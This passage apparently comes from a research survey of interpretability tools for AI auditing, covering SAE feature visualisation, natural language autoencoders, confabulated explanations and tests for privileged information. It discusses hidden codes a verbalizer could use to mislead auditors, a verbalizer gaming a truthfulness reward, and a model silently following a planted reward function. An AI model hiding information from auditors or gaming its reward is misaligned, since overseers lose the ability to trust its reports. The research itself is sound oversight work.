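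Shi and colleagues report the strongest persona steering of the methods they compared, on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. But their average leaves out answers with a coherence score of 40 or less, so it doesn't show how often steering made the text incoherent.

### Picturing the features of an image encoder

With image models, a generator can produce something people can look at. An image encoder such as CLIP, which maps pictures and captions into a shared space, turns a picture into a vector called an image embedding. Some image generators can take such an embedding and produce a matching picture. To see what an SAE feature represents, one can change its strength from *f* to *f*′ in an existing embedding *e* and have the generator render the result:

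*e* → *e* + (*f*′ − *f*)*d*

Here *d* is the feature's decoder direction. The rest of the embedding stays the same, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, used the image generator Kandinsky 2.2 to visualise the features of an SAE trained on 1.4 million CLIP embeddings. He made an "icon" for each feature by adding it at high strength to the same template picture. One icon shows an American robin, and another shows three of something. A human reviewer judged that 88% of 200 random icons clearly showed the intended change. Some features, including ones for text and compression artefacts, barely changed the template. The language model Gemini then wrote labels from the icons and the images that most activated each feature, and the reviewer rated 63% of a sample of these labels as good or great.

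Later work has replaced some of this human judgement with measurements. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) set one CLIP feature at a time to a high value and rendered it with the generator UnCLIP. They scored each picture from 0 to 1 on its similarity to the 16 images that most activate the feature. The average was 0.642 with all other features at zero and 0.654 when they started from a blank white image. These figures are hard to judge on their own, because unrelated pictures also have some similarity. The SAE features often produced noisy images.

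Kulkarni and colleagues also steered LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and found that 19% of 65,536 features were above average in both interpretability and steerability. About 39% were above average in interpretability and 44% in steerability, so 17% would be above average in both if the two were unrelated. An interpretable feature is therefore only slightly more likely than others to be useful for steering.

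### Whether the pictures help

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested whether editing a feature and rendering the result as an image helps to explain the feature. They changed features of individual image patches and rebuilt the picture with a decoder that needs no iterative denoising. One feature seemed to represent pale tail feathers, but the images that activated it were also consistent with the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail bright white, which suggested that the feature represents the tail's colour.

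For the main test, GPT-5.6-Terra had to decide which of two similar new images activated a feature more strongly. The table shows its accuracy for features of the image encoder DINOv3, where guessing would give 50%:

| Evidence about the feature | Bird photographs (NABirds) | General images (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Images with high activation | 66.3% | 74.7% |
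| High-activation images and rendered edits | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Images with high and low activation | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All of these images and rendered edits | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Adding rendered edits to the high- and low-activation images improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of encoder and dataset, but only by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Adding real images with low activation helped more. The written descriptions did worse than the high-activation images in every combination, even though the same model had written them. For fine visual differences, showing examples may therefore work better than describing the feature in words.

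### Details that come from the generator

A representation doesn't specify every pixel, so a generator that turns it into an image fills in the rest with whatever was common in its training images. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) introduced the Representation Conditional Diffusion Model (RCDM), which generates several images from the same representation using different random noise. According to *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), which uses this method, the representation contains the qualities that all the images share but not those that vary.

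A feature that appears in nearly all of a generator's images may come from its training data rather than from the embedding. Suppose an embedding contains "cow" but nothing about the background. If nearly all the cows in the generator's training images stand on grass, nearly all of its pictures will show grass, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the embedding encodes grass.

A generated picture can also look plausible when its representation is far from the one it is meant to show. In *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) used RCDM to generate pictures from the representations of 200 photographs in the image model ResNet-50, then ran those pictures through ResNet-50. The average squared distance between a picture's representation and the original was 277, while the average from the original to the nearest other photograph in the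 dataset was only 71. Part of the gap may arise because RCDM had trained on ImageNet and half of the photographs came from another dataset.

At each denoising step, Shirahama and colleagues' method estimates the finished picture, runs this estimate through the image model, and adjusts the next step to reduce the distance from the target representation. This lowered the average distance to 8.6, but each picture took about two and a half hours on one GPU. A close match doesn't guarantee a useful picture. In a test with CLIP, one picture had almost the same representation as a photograph of a grey fox, yet people could not recognise a fox in it. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that CLIP has an immature concept of a grey fox. The search may instead have found an odd picture that happens to have a similar representation.

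After editing a feature, one can check whether it changed as intended. Gu and colleagues found that features of single patches changed in the right direction in 64.4% of cases. Features of the encoder's summary of the whole image, which they edited by changing a combination of patch features, did so in 87.0% of cases. When a feature does not change as intended, the visible change in the picture is poor evidence of what that feature represents.

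## Testing whether an explanation matches the activation

Researchers can test a written description by reconstructing the activation from the text, much as they can test a rendered picture by running it back through the image model. A good reconstruction score is weak evidence for any particular claim in the text, so they have also tried several other tests, mostly on NLAs.

### Reconstruction from the text

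*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) shows that an NLA can score well with bad descriptions. Zhang and Turner altered the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start, in one case making every statement implausible. The resulting NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard one, though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. According to Denamganaï, its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard NLA. Even for the standard NLA, only 7.6% of statements counted as plausible.

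Dingeto looked at what the score depends on, using a released NLA for the same model. He measured reconstruction as

(cos − floor) / (1 − floor)

where cos is the cosine between the activation and its reconstruction, and the floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations they do not belong to. The descriptions scored 0.84. Paraphrasing them made little difference, but masking their content words made the score collapse. It seems to depend on the general subject of the text and much less on specific facts.

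### Checking claims against the input

The most direct test compares the description with the text the target model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6 activations and judge each one. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about names, which were true more often than claims about quotations and other details. False claims were usually still related to the text. For example, the NLA described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real chronicle of the right dynasty that the passage didn't name.

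They also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. Claims in the final token's description were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. This would be expected if the verbalizer fills gaps with guesses, since the guesses would vary between descriptions. But a repeated claim can still be false, because neighbouring activations are similar and could lead to the same mistake. An auditor who relies on repetition can also miss something real, such as the secret words in Bazzani and Mossing's tests, which rarely showed up beyond the start of the assistant's turn.

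The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during joint training. But in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three smaller open models and found that the share of claims that the input contradicted or didn't support rose with FVE. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, this share was between 76% and 93%.

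One source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicates that someone's real name is coming up, but gives it first as "Kristopher Ellis" and then as "Tracy Ellzell". Descriptions like this can still be useful. A model that read only the descriptions from the released NLAs picked a text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

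The two studies used different target models, judges and definitions, so it is hard to say why their trends differ. Lek and colleagues' definition is also strict, since a claim without support in the input might correctly describe what the model expects next, or something about its processing that the text doesn't mention. Neither study can check claims about such processing, which are the ones auditors care about most. A wrong name in a description is a reason to doubt its claims about the model's motives, but the error rate for motives could be higher or lower than for names.

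### Deleting or changing one claim

If the reconstructor relies on a claim, removing that claim should make the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that, on average, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Among false claims, removing those related to the text had a larger effect than removing unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the method is a poor way to decide whether a particular claim is true.

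Dingeto replaced each claim with a false alternative and left the rest of the description unchanged. He counted a claim as grounded if the replacement lowered the reconstruction score by more than a threshold. For example, suppose the floor is 0.5 and the replacement lowers the cosine from 0.92 to 0.90. The score falls from 0.84 to 0.80, so the claim is grounded with a threshold of 0.02 but not with one of 0.05.

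Of 1,517 specific claims, only 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, and 2.1% at 0.05. These figures are lower bounds because the test misses many grounded claims. In a control with topics that the activations were known to contain, it recovered the topic only 28% of the time. Repetition could be one reason. If a description mentions a rabbit ten times, changing one mention leaves the reconstructor with nine others.

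A grounded claim can also be false, since a false claim may help the reconstructor by pointing to the right region of activation space. A true claim may have no effect on the reconstruction if it adds nothing to the rest of the description.

Many of the details may not be in the activation. Dingeto found that probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject. The warm start could make this worse. Claude can read the text it summarizes, and its prompt invites it to include examples from that text. A verbalizer that learns the same style has only one activation to work from, so it may invent the quotations.

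### Paraphrase and translation

A hidden code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor might depend on word choice or the order of the points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by rewriting descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor.

Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. Removing contradictory claims or cutting the description to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially, and these effects may have grown late in training. But both edits remove information, so a drop is expected even without a code.

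However, a code can also consist of false claims, such as "Oklahoma" for Texas, and those would survive translation.

The private codes in Dingeto's small synthetic NLAs were of this kind. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of grounded claims in the parts that carried codes fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor was not just worse overall. In one case, the code used a claim about something the target model had not yet read, so the activation could not have contained it.

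### When two models share a code

Denamganaï's analysis, published in October 2026, treats the problem as one of emergent communication, the study of how agents develop a shared language. In the basic game, a speaker sees something and sends a message, and a listener acts on the message. The philosopher David Lewis argued that a signal's meaning is just the convention the speaker and listener settle on. Here the verbalizer is the speaker, and the reconstructor is the listener, which has to rebuild the activation from the message. An auditor reads the same messages but has to decide which of several possible accounts is true, and the verbalizer was never trained to help with that.

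Swapping "Texas" and "Oklahoma" is a simple case of Denamganaï's proof about reconstruction scores. In general, let *R*(*z*) be the reconstruction of a description *z*. The verbalizer can apply any reversible relabelling *σ* to what it writes, as long as the reconstructor undoes it first:

*R*(*σ*⁻¹(*σ*(*z*))) = *R*(*z*)

An auditor who doesn't know about *σ* would do exactly as well as one who misread the original descriptions according to the same rule.

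To find out whether codes are a problem in practice, Denamganaï tested the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on about 95 conversations each. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, such as what the user had asked for, and up to eight false versions of each account with one or two details changed. A judge model then read the NLA's description and picked the account that fitted it best.

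Some false accounts are easy to spot without any evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with descriptions from other conversations. For Qwen, the judge ranked the true account above a false one 61.5% of the time with the right description and 56.3% with the wrong one. The right description closed (0.615 − 0.563)/(1 − 0.563), or about 12%, of the gap between the wrong description's score and a perfect one. For Gemma it closed about 26%. When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, the judge scored 85.7% for Qwen. The descriptions made it fairly easy to recognise the conversation but not to get its details right.

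A hidden code could explain this if the descriptions contained information that only the reconstructor could use. Denamganaï therefore ran the test with reconstructors, converting the description and each account into vectors and choosing the account closest to the description. On Qwen's descriptions, Qwen's own reconstructor closed 17.8% of the gap and Gemma's closed 18.1%, so training the describer and reconstructor together gave no advantage. When a paraphrase replaced the true account, neither gain was distinguishable from zero, which suggests that both reconstructors had relied on similar wording in the description and the true account.

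The results for Gemma were less clear. Its own reconstructor did 12.2 percentage points better than Qwen's on the original accounts, as one would expect from a shared code, but 18 points worse on the paraphrased ones. Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal. A hidden code can't be the main problem, because both of Qwen's readers also did badly. Each description came from a single activation near the end of the conversation, and a linear probe on that activation didn't do much better, so the activation may not have contained many of the details.

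### Agreement with SAE features

Researchers can check an explanation against SAE features without using the reconstructor. An SAE encoder is a much simpler calculation than a language model, so it is less able to add information that isn't in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the features and descriptions generally agree, which is some evidence in the NLA's favour.

Comparing a description with SAE features mostly tests whether its themes are right. A feature for Korean history would support the claim that the text is about the Joseon dynasty, but it would also support any claim about a Joseon king, whether or not the text mentions him. That would explain how the descriptions could agree well with SAE features even though many of their details were false. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the SAE may lack a feature for the concept or the feature may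 have a bad label.

### Steering with an edited description

None of these tests show whether the target model uses the information in the description. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into steering vectors.

For the couplet that Opus 4.6 normally ends with "rabbit", researchers took the NLA's description at the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout. They used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, and used the difference between the two as the steering vector. The overall success rate was only about half. "Rabbit" endings disappeared once the vector was at least half as long as the original activation, but fewer than 80% of the completions then ended with "mouse" or "house", because some became partly incoherent.

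They also tried replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, which had no effect on Opus 4.6. Reconstruction error may be part of the reason. If both reconstructions contain the same error *e*, subtracting one from the other removes it:

(*h* + *e* + mouse) − (*h* + *e* + rabbit) = mouse − rabbit

Replacing the activation leaves *e* in place. The choice of layer may also matter. On Haiku 3.5, replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA used the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme planning.

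The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the vector might simply make that word more likely, regardless of what the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a reward function that gives a reward of 0.2 for an even number and 0 for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number.

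The researchers took descriptions of the activation at the end of the reward function and changed only the words about reward, so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized". They averaged the steering vectors from five such descriptions, added the average at that one token, and repeated this ten times. Opus gave odd numbers much more often than it did without steering, and more often than with a random vector. All its answers were numbers.

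Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward, and that this belief comes before the choice of a number. They also warn that the behaviour is brittle. Whether Opus gives even numbers at all depends on the size of the reward and on small changes to the prompt, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker interpretation. The steering vector contains the content of the edit, so Opus may respond as if the prompt had said that even numbers were penalized. This would show that something at that token affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs.

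A more general problem with using steering to test a description is that the reconstructor can turn any text into a direction, including text that was never true of the activation. For example, the idea that even numbers are penalized was not in the original prompt, and adding it still worked. A useful control would be to edit a claim known to be false, such as the white jacket in the rabbit description, and measure how much the output changes. If the effect were similar, successful steering would be weak evidence that the original claim was true.

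### Training for true claims

Reconstruction doesn't reward truth, but one could add a reward for it. Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The verbalizer's score improved, but an independent check showed no increase in grounded claims. It had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences in ways that raised the score.

Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the text up to the activation, four continuations of it and a group of descriptions, and gives each description a score *s* from 1 to 9. Specific, correct claims raise the score and false ones lower it. The amount added to the reconstruction reward is

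0.0213 · (*s* − 5)/4

A score of 9 therefore adds 0.0213, a 5 adds nothing and a 1 subtracts 0.0213. Bazzani and Mossing chose these values so that accuracy would account for about half of the variation in the reward.

They apply the reward only briefly because penalizing false claims from the start made the descriptions vague. For a test text announcing a Korean language event at Cornell, the standard NLA's description placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. With the penalty, the description became an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is safer but much less informative. When they applied the reward briefly, vagueness rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6 on their scale, though the NLA became somewhat worse at naming concepts injected into the target model.

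The judge can only check claims about the text and its likely continuation. Its instructions are to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, so the training doesn't directly make those claims more reliable. Lek and colleagues add that using the source text as a guide could make descriptions less faithful to what the activation itself contains.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, keeps the text out of the reward and replaces the reconstructor with a diffusion model. An ordinary reconstructor outputs a single guess, which useful information may not improve. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, so the best single guess is still zero, as it was without the description. A diffusion model that also receives a noisy copy of the activation can use the description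 to choose between the directions that remain plausible, and the verbalizer gets a reward for providing it.

The table shows the share of claims that the input contradicted or did not support:

| Target model | Released NLA | Lek and colleagues' standard NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

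Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as the standard ones for answering questions about the text, and they were better written. They also contained fewer false claims, but the reason is less clear, because the new reward doesn't check for truth either. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs may have contributed. Even for Gemma, three in five claims had no support in the input.

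## Whether explanations reveal more than the input text

An accurate description of an activation can still give an auditor no information beyond what was in the prompt. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues argue that this may explain much of verbalizers' apparent success. A verbalizer could recover the text, or its gist, from the activation and then answer from its own knowledge, without conveying any privileged information.

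### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues began with six kinds of factual question that earlier studies had used to evaluate verbalizers. The target model processed a short text that mentioned, for example, a country, an athlete or a product. The verbalizer had to name the country's currency, the athlete's sport or the company behind the product. As a baseline, an ordinary copy of the same model received the text and the question but no activations.

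With Llama-3.1-8B as both target and verbalizer, the text-only baseline and a verbalizer trained on LatentQA's data both had an average accuracy of 0.64, while Patchscopes scored 0.38. With Ministral-8B, the baseline did best at 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the LatentQA-trained verbalizer and 0.27 for Patchscopes. The Patchscopes figures are unstable, since running the same Llama experiment in sequence instead of in parallel raised the Patchscopes average to 0.49.

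The trained Llama verbalizer beat the baseline on some questions, such as athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76). This may be partly because an answer only counted if it appeared within 20 tokens, which penalizes wordy models. The experiment doesn't show that verbalizers ignore activations, because the verbalizer needs them to identify the athlete. But a good score on these questions isn't evidence that it detects anything about the target model beyond the input text.

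### Recovering the text first

This explanation works only if the activations contain enough of the text. Li and colleagues tested this by training a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its layer 15 activations. Given the activations of every token, it reproduced new texts almost word for word, scoring about 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. From a single activation, the best score was 13. These reconstructions often kept the form of a sentence but got the names wrong, for instance replacing "Pizza Hut Park" with "the Emirates Stadium".

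An ordinary Llama then answered the six kinds of question from the reconstructed texts. Its average accuracy was 0.64, the same as the trained verbalizer's, when the texts were reconstructed from all the activations, and about 0.3 when they were reconstructed from only one. Patchscopes reached 0.38 by trying many layers, but its accuracy was about 0.1 when it could use only one layer.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) further supports this baseline. It describes a small decoder that learns to reconstruct the source text without training on any questions. After a round of preference training, the decoder outperformed verbalizers trained on question answering.

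### When the target and the verbalizer know different things

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented 72 people and wrote 500 biographies and interviews about each. In the plausible version, the facts fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, the same names are paired with other people's facts, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, everything is made up, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

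They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama on each version and recorded its activations on a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz". The verbalizer, which had never trained on the biographies, then had to name the person's country. The table shows how often it was right:

| Facts the target learned | Facts used for scoring | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
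| Plausible | Plausible | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Shuffled | Plausible | not reported | 14% | 94% |
| Fantasy | Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 72% does not show that the verbalizer had privileged information, even though it is twice the text-only score. The verbalizer must have relied mainly on what the names suggested, because it gave the plausible country even more often, 94% of the time, when the target had learned a different one.

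The zeros for the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The target had learned the facts, since it could give the right country 86% of the time when prompted with the start of a sentence such as "Gravos Brixuna is from". However, nothing in "My name is Gravos Brixuna" calls for a country, so the target may not have retrieved one by layer 15. In a related experiment with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe on these activations averaged only about 25% accuracy. The verbalizer may have failed because the activations contained little information about the country. That wouldn't justify its answers about the shuffled people, though, because a faithful verbalizer shouldn't name a country when it has no information about one.

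Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, pairing a verbalizer trained on the fantasy facts with an ordinary Llama as the target, which had not been trained on them. The verbalizer still got about 27% of the answers right. Some of these could be lucky guesses, because the verbalizer had learned the short list of possible answers, but it was right about people's favourite food 45% of the time.

A verbalizer could still convey privileged information. Li and colleagues suggest finding inputs to which two models respond differently and checking whether the verbalizer's answer changes with the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar test, in which three models processed the same text. Each had been fine-tuned from the same base model to hint at a different secret word. An NLA verbalizer trained only on the base model gave a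 different answer for each. If it had only been recovering the text, its answers would have been the same. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA can name most such secret words from the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's.

### Knowledge that a model does not report

Researchers put the secret words there. Bazzani and Mossing looked in an ordinary model for information that it picks up from a text but can't or won't give when asked. They chose the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English, and removed texts that gave the answer away. They asked Qwen3-8B about each attribute in 32 different wordings, giving it either the document or NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random points in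 the document.

For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the input text. This is good evidence against the inversion objection, that the verbalizer merely recovers the text. The verbalizer is a modified copy of Qwen, so descriptions that only recovered the text should have been no more useful to Qwen than the text itself. The variety of wordings also makes it unlikely that a badly phrased question caused Qwen's lower accuracy with the text.

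However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the documents alone, so the information was in the text. It is privileged in the sense that prompting Qwen doesn't reveal it, but an auditor could get it by giving the document to a stronger model. The result would matter more for a frontier model, because there is no stronger model to read the documents. Bazzani and Mossing point out that testing a frontier model would require attributes that it can't already report.

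Some of the improvement could also come from the verbalizer's training. Its warm start used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have taught it to comment on a writer's style or background when Qwen normally would not. Training another copy of Qwen to write the same kind of summary from the text instead of the activations could test this. If its summaries helped just as much, the activations would not be responsible for the improvement.

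### Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt

Auditors often want to know why a model did something. A correct explanation should help them predict what the model would do with a different prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help with such predictions.

They built a pipeline in which an AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a target model's responses, mostly to real user prompts. The agent then edits the prompt and samples new responses to see whether the behaviour changes. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B about a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 samples, Gemma's responses said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake, so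 the original names had apparently caused the error.

For the main test, another language model read the original transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. Half of the edits in the initial test set had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and the other half by at most 15. The table shows the AUROC on the 1,294 cases that remained after quality checks:

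| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's considerably worse. The tools also didn't help when Qwen3-8B was the target, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing each tool's prompts and settings.

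The predictors took the tools' output into account. In one case, Gemma recommended a model that can't generate text as the best choice for a chatbot, and the proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't, so Opus correctly lowered its estimate that the edit would matter from 50% to 25%. In another case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned, because it had copied a default value from an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

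In both examples, the descriptions led Opus to expect less of an effect, as they generally did. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that made no difference but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 edits that had an effect. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the edits that had an effect and 30% of those that did not, but most of what they revealed was already clear from the transcript.

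Karvonen and colleagues also looked for privileged information by training models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. If a model can draw on its internal state, it should predict these effects better than another model trained on the same data. They tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

Verbalizers might still be useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had considered, but in a small test, language models often suggested the same explanations from a description of the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues took four case studies in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to explain a behaviour. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, both trained before the case studies came out, and asked for five possible causes. In at least 60% of attempts, the NLA's explanation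 was among the first three. However, whoever wrote the descriptions already knew the NLA's explanations. A list of guesses doesn't show which one is right, but the study found no sign that verbalizers help with that either.

The negative result may not carry over to audits. Karvonen and colleagues point out in a blog post about the study that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, while audits often concern more sophisticated behaviour that may have a clearer representation in the activations. Auditors also tend to make claims about what a model believed, not about what it would have done under other conditions. But claims about belief often imply a prediction. For example, learning that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission check is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed it otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal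 claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

### Does naming a state explain the behaviour?

Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from explaining it, which suggests one reason why NLA descriptions mention the right things without helping much with predictions. Their example is a description with two claims, that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the words to find the right region of activation space. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not affect the reconstruction, and a good score would be no evidence for that claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion tests can't show whether this happens, because they only deleted claims about the input text.

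Claims about what a state does can affect the reconstruction. For instance, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description produced a vector that changed Opus 4.6's choice of numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that the score depends only on where the words move the reconstruction, not on whether the words are true.

Šekrst and Geld are right that naming a state is not enough to explain a behaviour. If a verbalizer writes "Texas", that doesn't show that the model used Texas to reach "Austin". Researchers needed an intervention to establish that. It is even harder to show that a model holds a belief. If an NLA reports that a model believes it is being tested, researchers can make the prompt more realistic and see whether the reports become less frequent. But as Šekrst and Geld note, a state that only tracks how artificial a prompt looks would respond in the same way.

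Still, the line between identifying and explaining is not always sharp. A description that correctly identifies a plan to end a line with "rabbit" also predicts what the model will write. Even a description that doesn't state a cause can help researchers decide where to intervene. The argument also applies only to verbalizers trained for reconstruction. A verbalizer trained on measured causes, such as the results of Karvonen and colleagues' prompt edits, would be rewarded for correct causal claims. It could learn to make them only if activations contain the necessary information, and the negative result doesn't settle whether they do.

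Šekrst and Geld propose a check for existing NLAs that needs few resources. Researchers would edit a claim about what a state does. If the reconstruction stays the same, they would mark the original claim as unverified. If it changes, they would steer with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. This could expose some empty claims, but a false claim might still pass.

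### Controls for a convincing test

A text-only baseline should be at least as capable as the verbalizer and have the same number of attempts. On the shuffled biographies, Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each question, one for each layer of the verbalizer, and its answer counted as correct if any attempt was. It gave the right favourite sport for 24% of people. The text-only model did so for 3%, which rose to 19% when Li and colleagues gave it 32 attempts as well. Evaluations should also vary the wording of the questions, since one harmless rewording cut accuracy on one of the six factual tasks by as much as 60%.

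To rule out the verbalizer's own knowledge as the source of an explanation, researchers should run the same text through target models that have learned different things, as in the secret-word test. They also need to confirm, for example with a probe, that the activations they give the verbalizer contain the difference. Otherwise, a failure could mean either that the verbalizer missed the information or that the activations didn't contain it.

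Testing claims about causes requires target models that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one could train two copies of a model to recommend the same laptop for the same request, one because of its price and the other because of its brand. The copies would be indistinguishable from the prompt and answer alone. A good verbalizer should give different reasons for the two copies, and those reasons should predict which copy changes its recommendation when the price goes up.

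Even a verbalizer that passed this test might fail on ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning often leaves concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt, which makes them easy to spot. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as the parameter names in randomNum, and nothing distinguishes it from the rest of the text.

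## Transfer to other tasks, model versions and architectures

Most of these tools explain one layer of one model, and rebuilding them for every new model is expensive. Whether researchers can reuse a tool depends on what has changed since they trained it. Training a new SAE on the same layer doesn't change the activations. Fine-tuning the model shifts them, and a different model has its own activation space, often with a different number of dimensions.

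### A new dictionary for the same model

Meng and colleagues trained their verbalizer for Gemma 3 27B on labels from a dictionary of 262,000 features. They then gave it directions from a separate dictionary of 65,000 features for the same layer. Both sets of directions lie in the same space, so this required no further training. The table shows how often a judge accepted the verbalizer's labels as matching Neuronpedia's:

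| Dictionary | Training standard | Gold | Gold, start of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262,000 features (used in training) | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |
| 65,000 features (new) | 64.4% | 65.9% | 56.5% |

The verbalizer clearly works on the new dictionary, but the higher figures aren't evidence that it works better there, because each dictionary has its own test features. A smaller dictionary may have more general features, which are easier to label, but that wouldn't explain the drop for features at the start.

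Both dictionaries also come from the same collection, Gemma Scope 2, and may contain many nearly identical directions. If so, the verbalizer could do well partly by reproducing labels from training. Li, Guo and colleagues used a baseline within one dictionary that copies the label of the most similar training direction. Applying that baseline across the two dictionaries would show how much of the result comes from reproducing labels.

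### A new task

NLA verbalizers fine-tuned to answer questions did better than an untrained copy of the target model, but often no better than a copy pretrained to write the tokens that precede an activation. Because that pretraining is simpler, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't consider NLA training the most practical way to build a good activation oracle.

Too much of the simpler pretraining could interfere with the new task, though. After two or three million examples, the models attempted to reproduce the preceding text in the hint test instead of answering the question. Simple rewordings of a question also changed scores by about 10%, so small differences between the two starting points are hard to interpret.

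Training a verbalizer on a new task can also make it worse at earlier ones. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a verbalizer to classify and summarise texts from their activations, then fine-tuned it to retrieve facts. Its BERTScore, which measures how similar in meaning an answer is to a reference, rose from 0.143 to 0.366 for facts but fell from 0.314 to 0.195 for the original tasks. Training on all the tasks together avoided this trade-off: the scores were 0.361 for facts and 0.314 for the original tasks.

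### A new version of the same model

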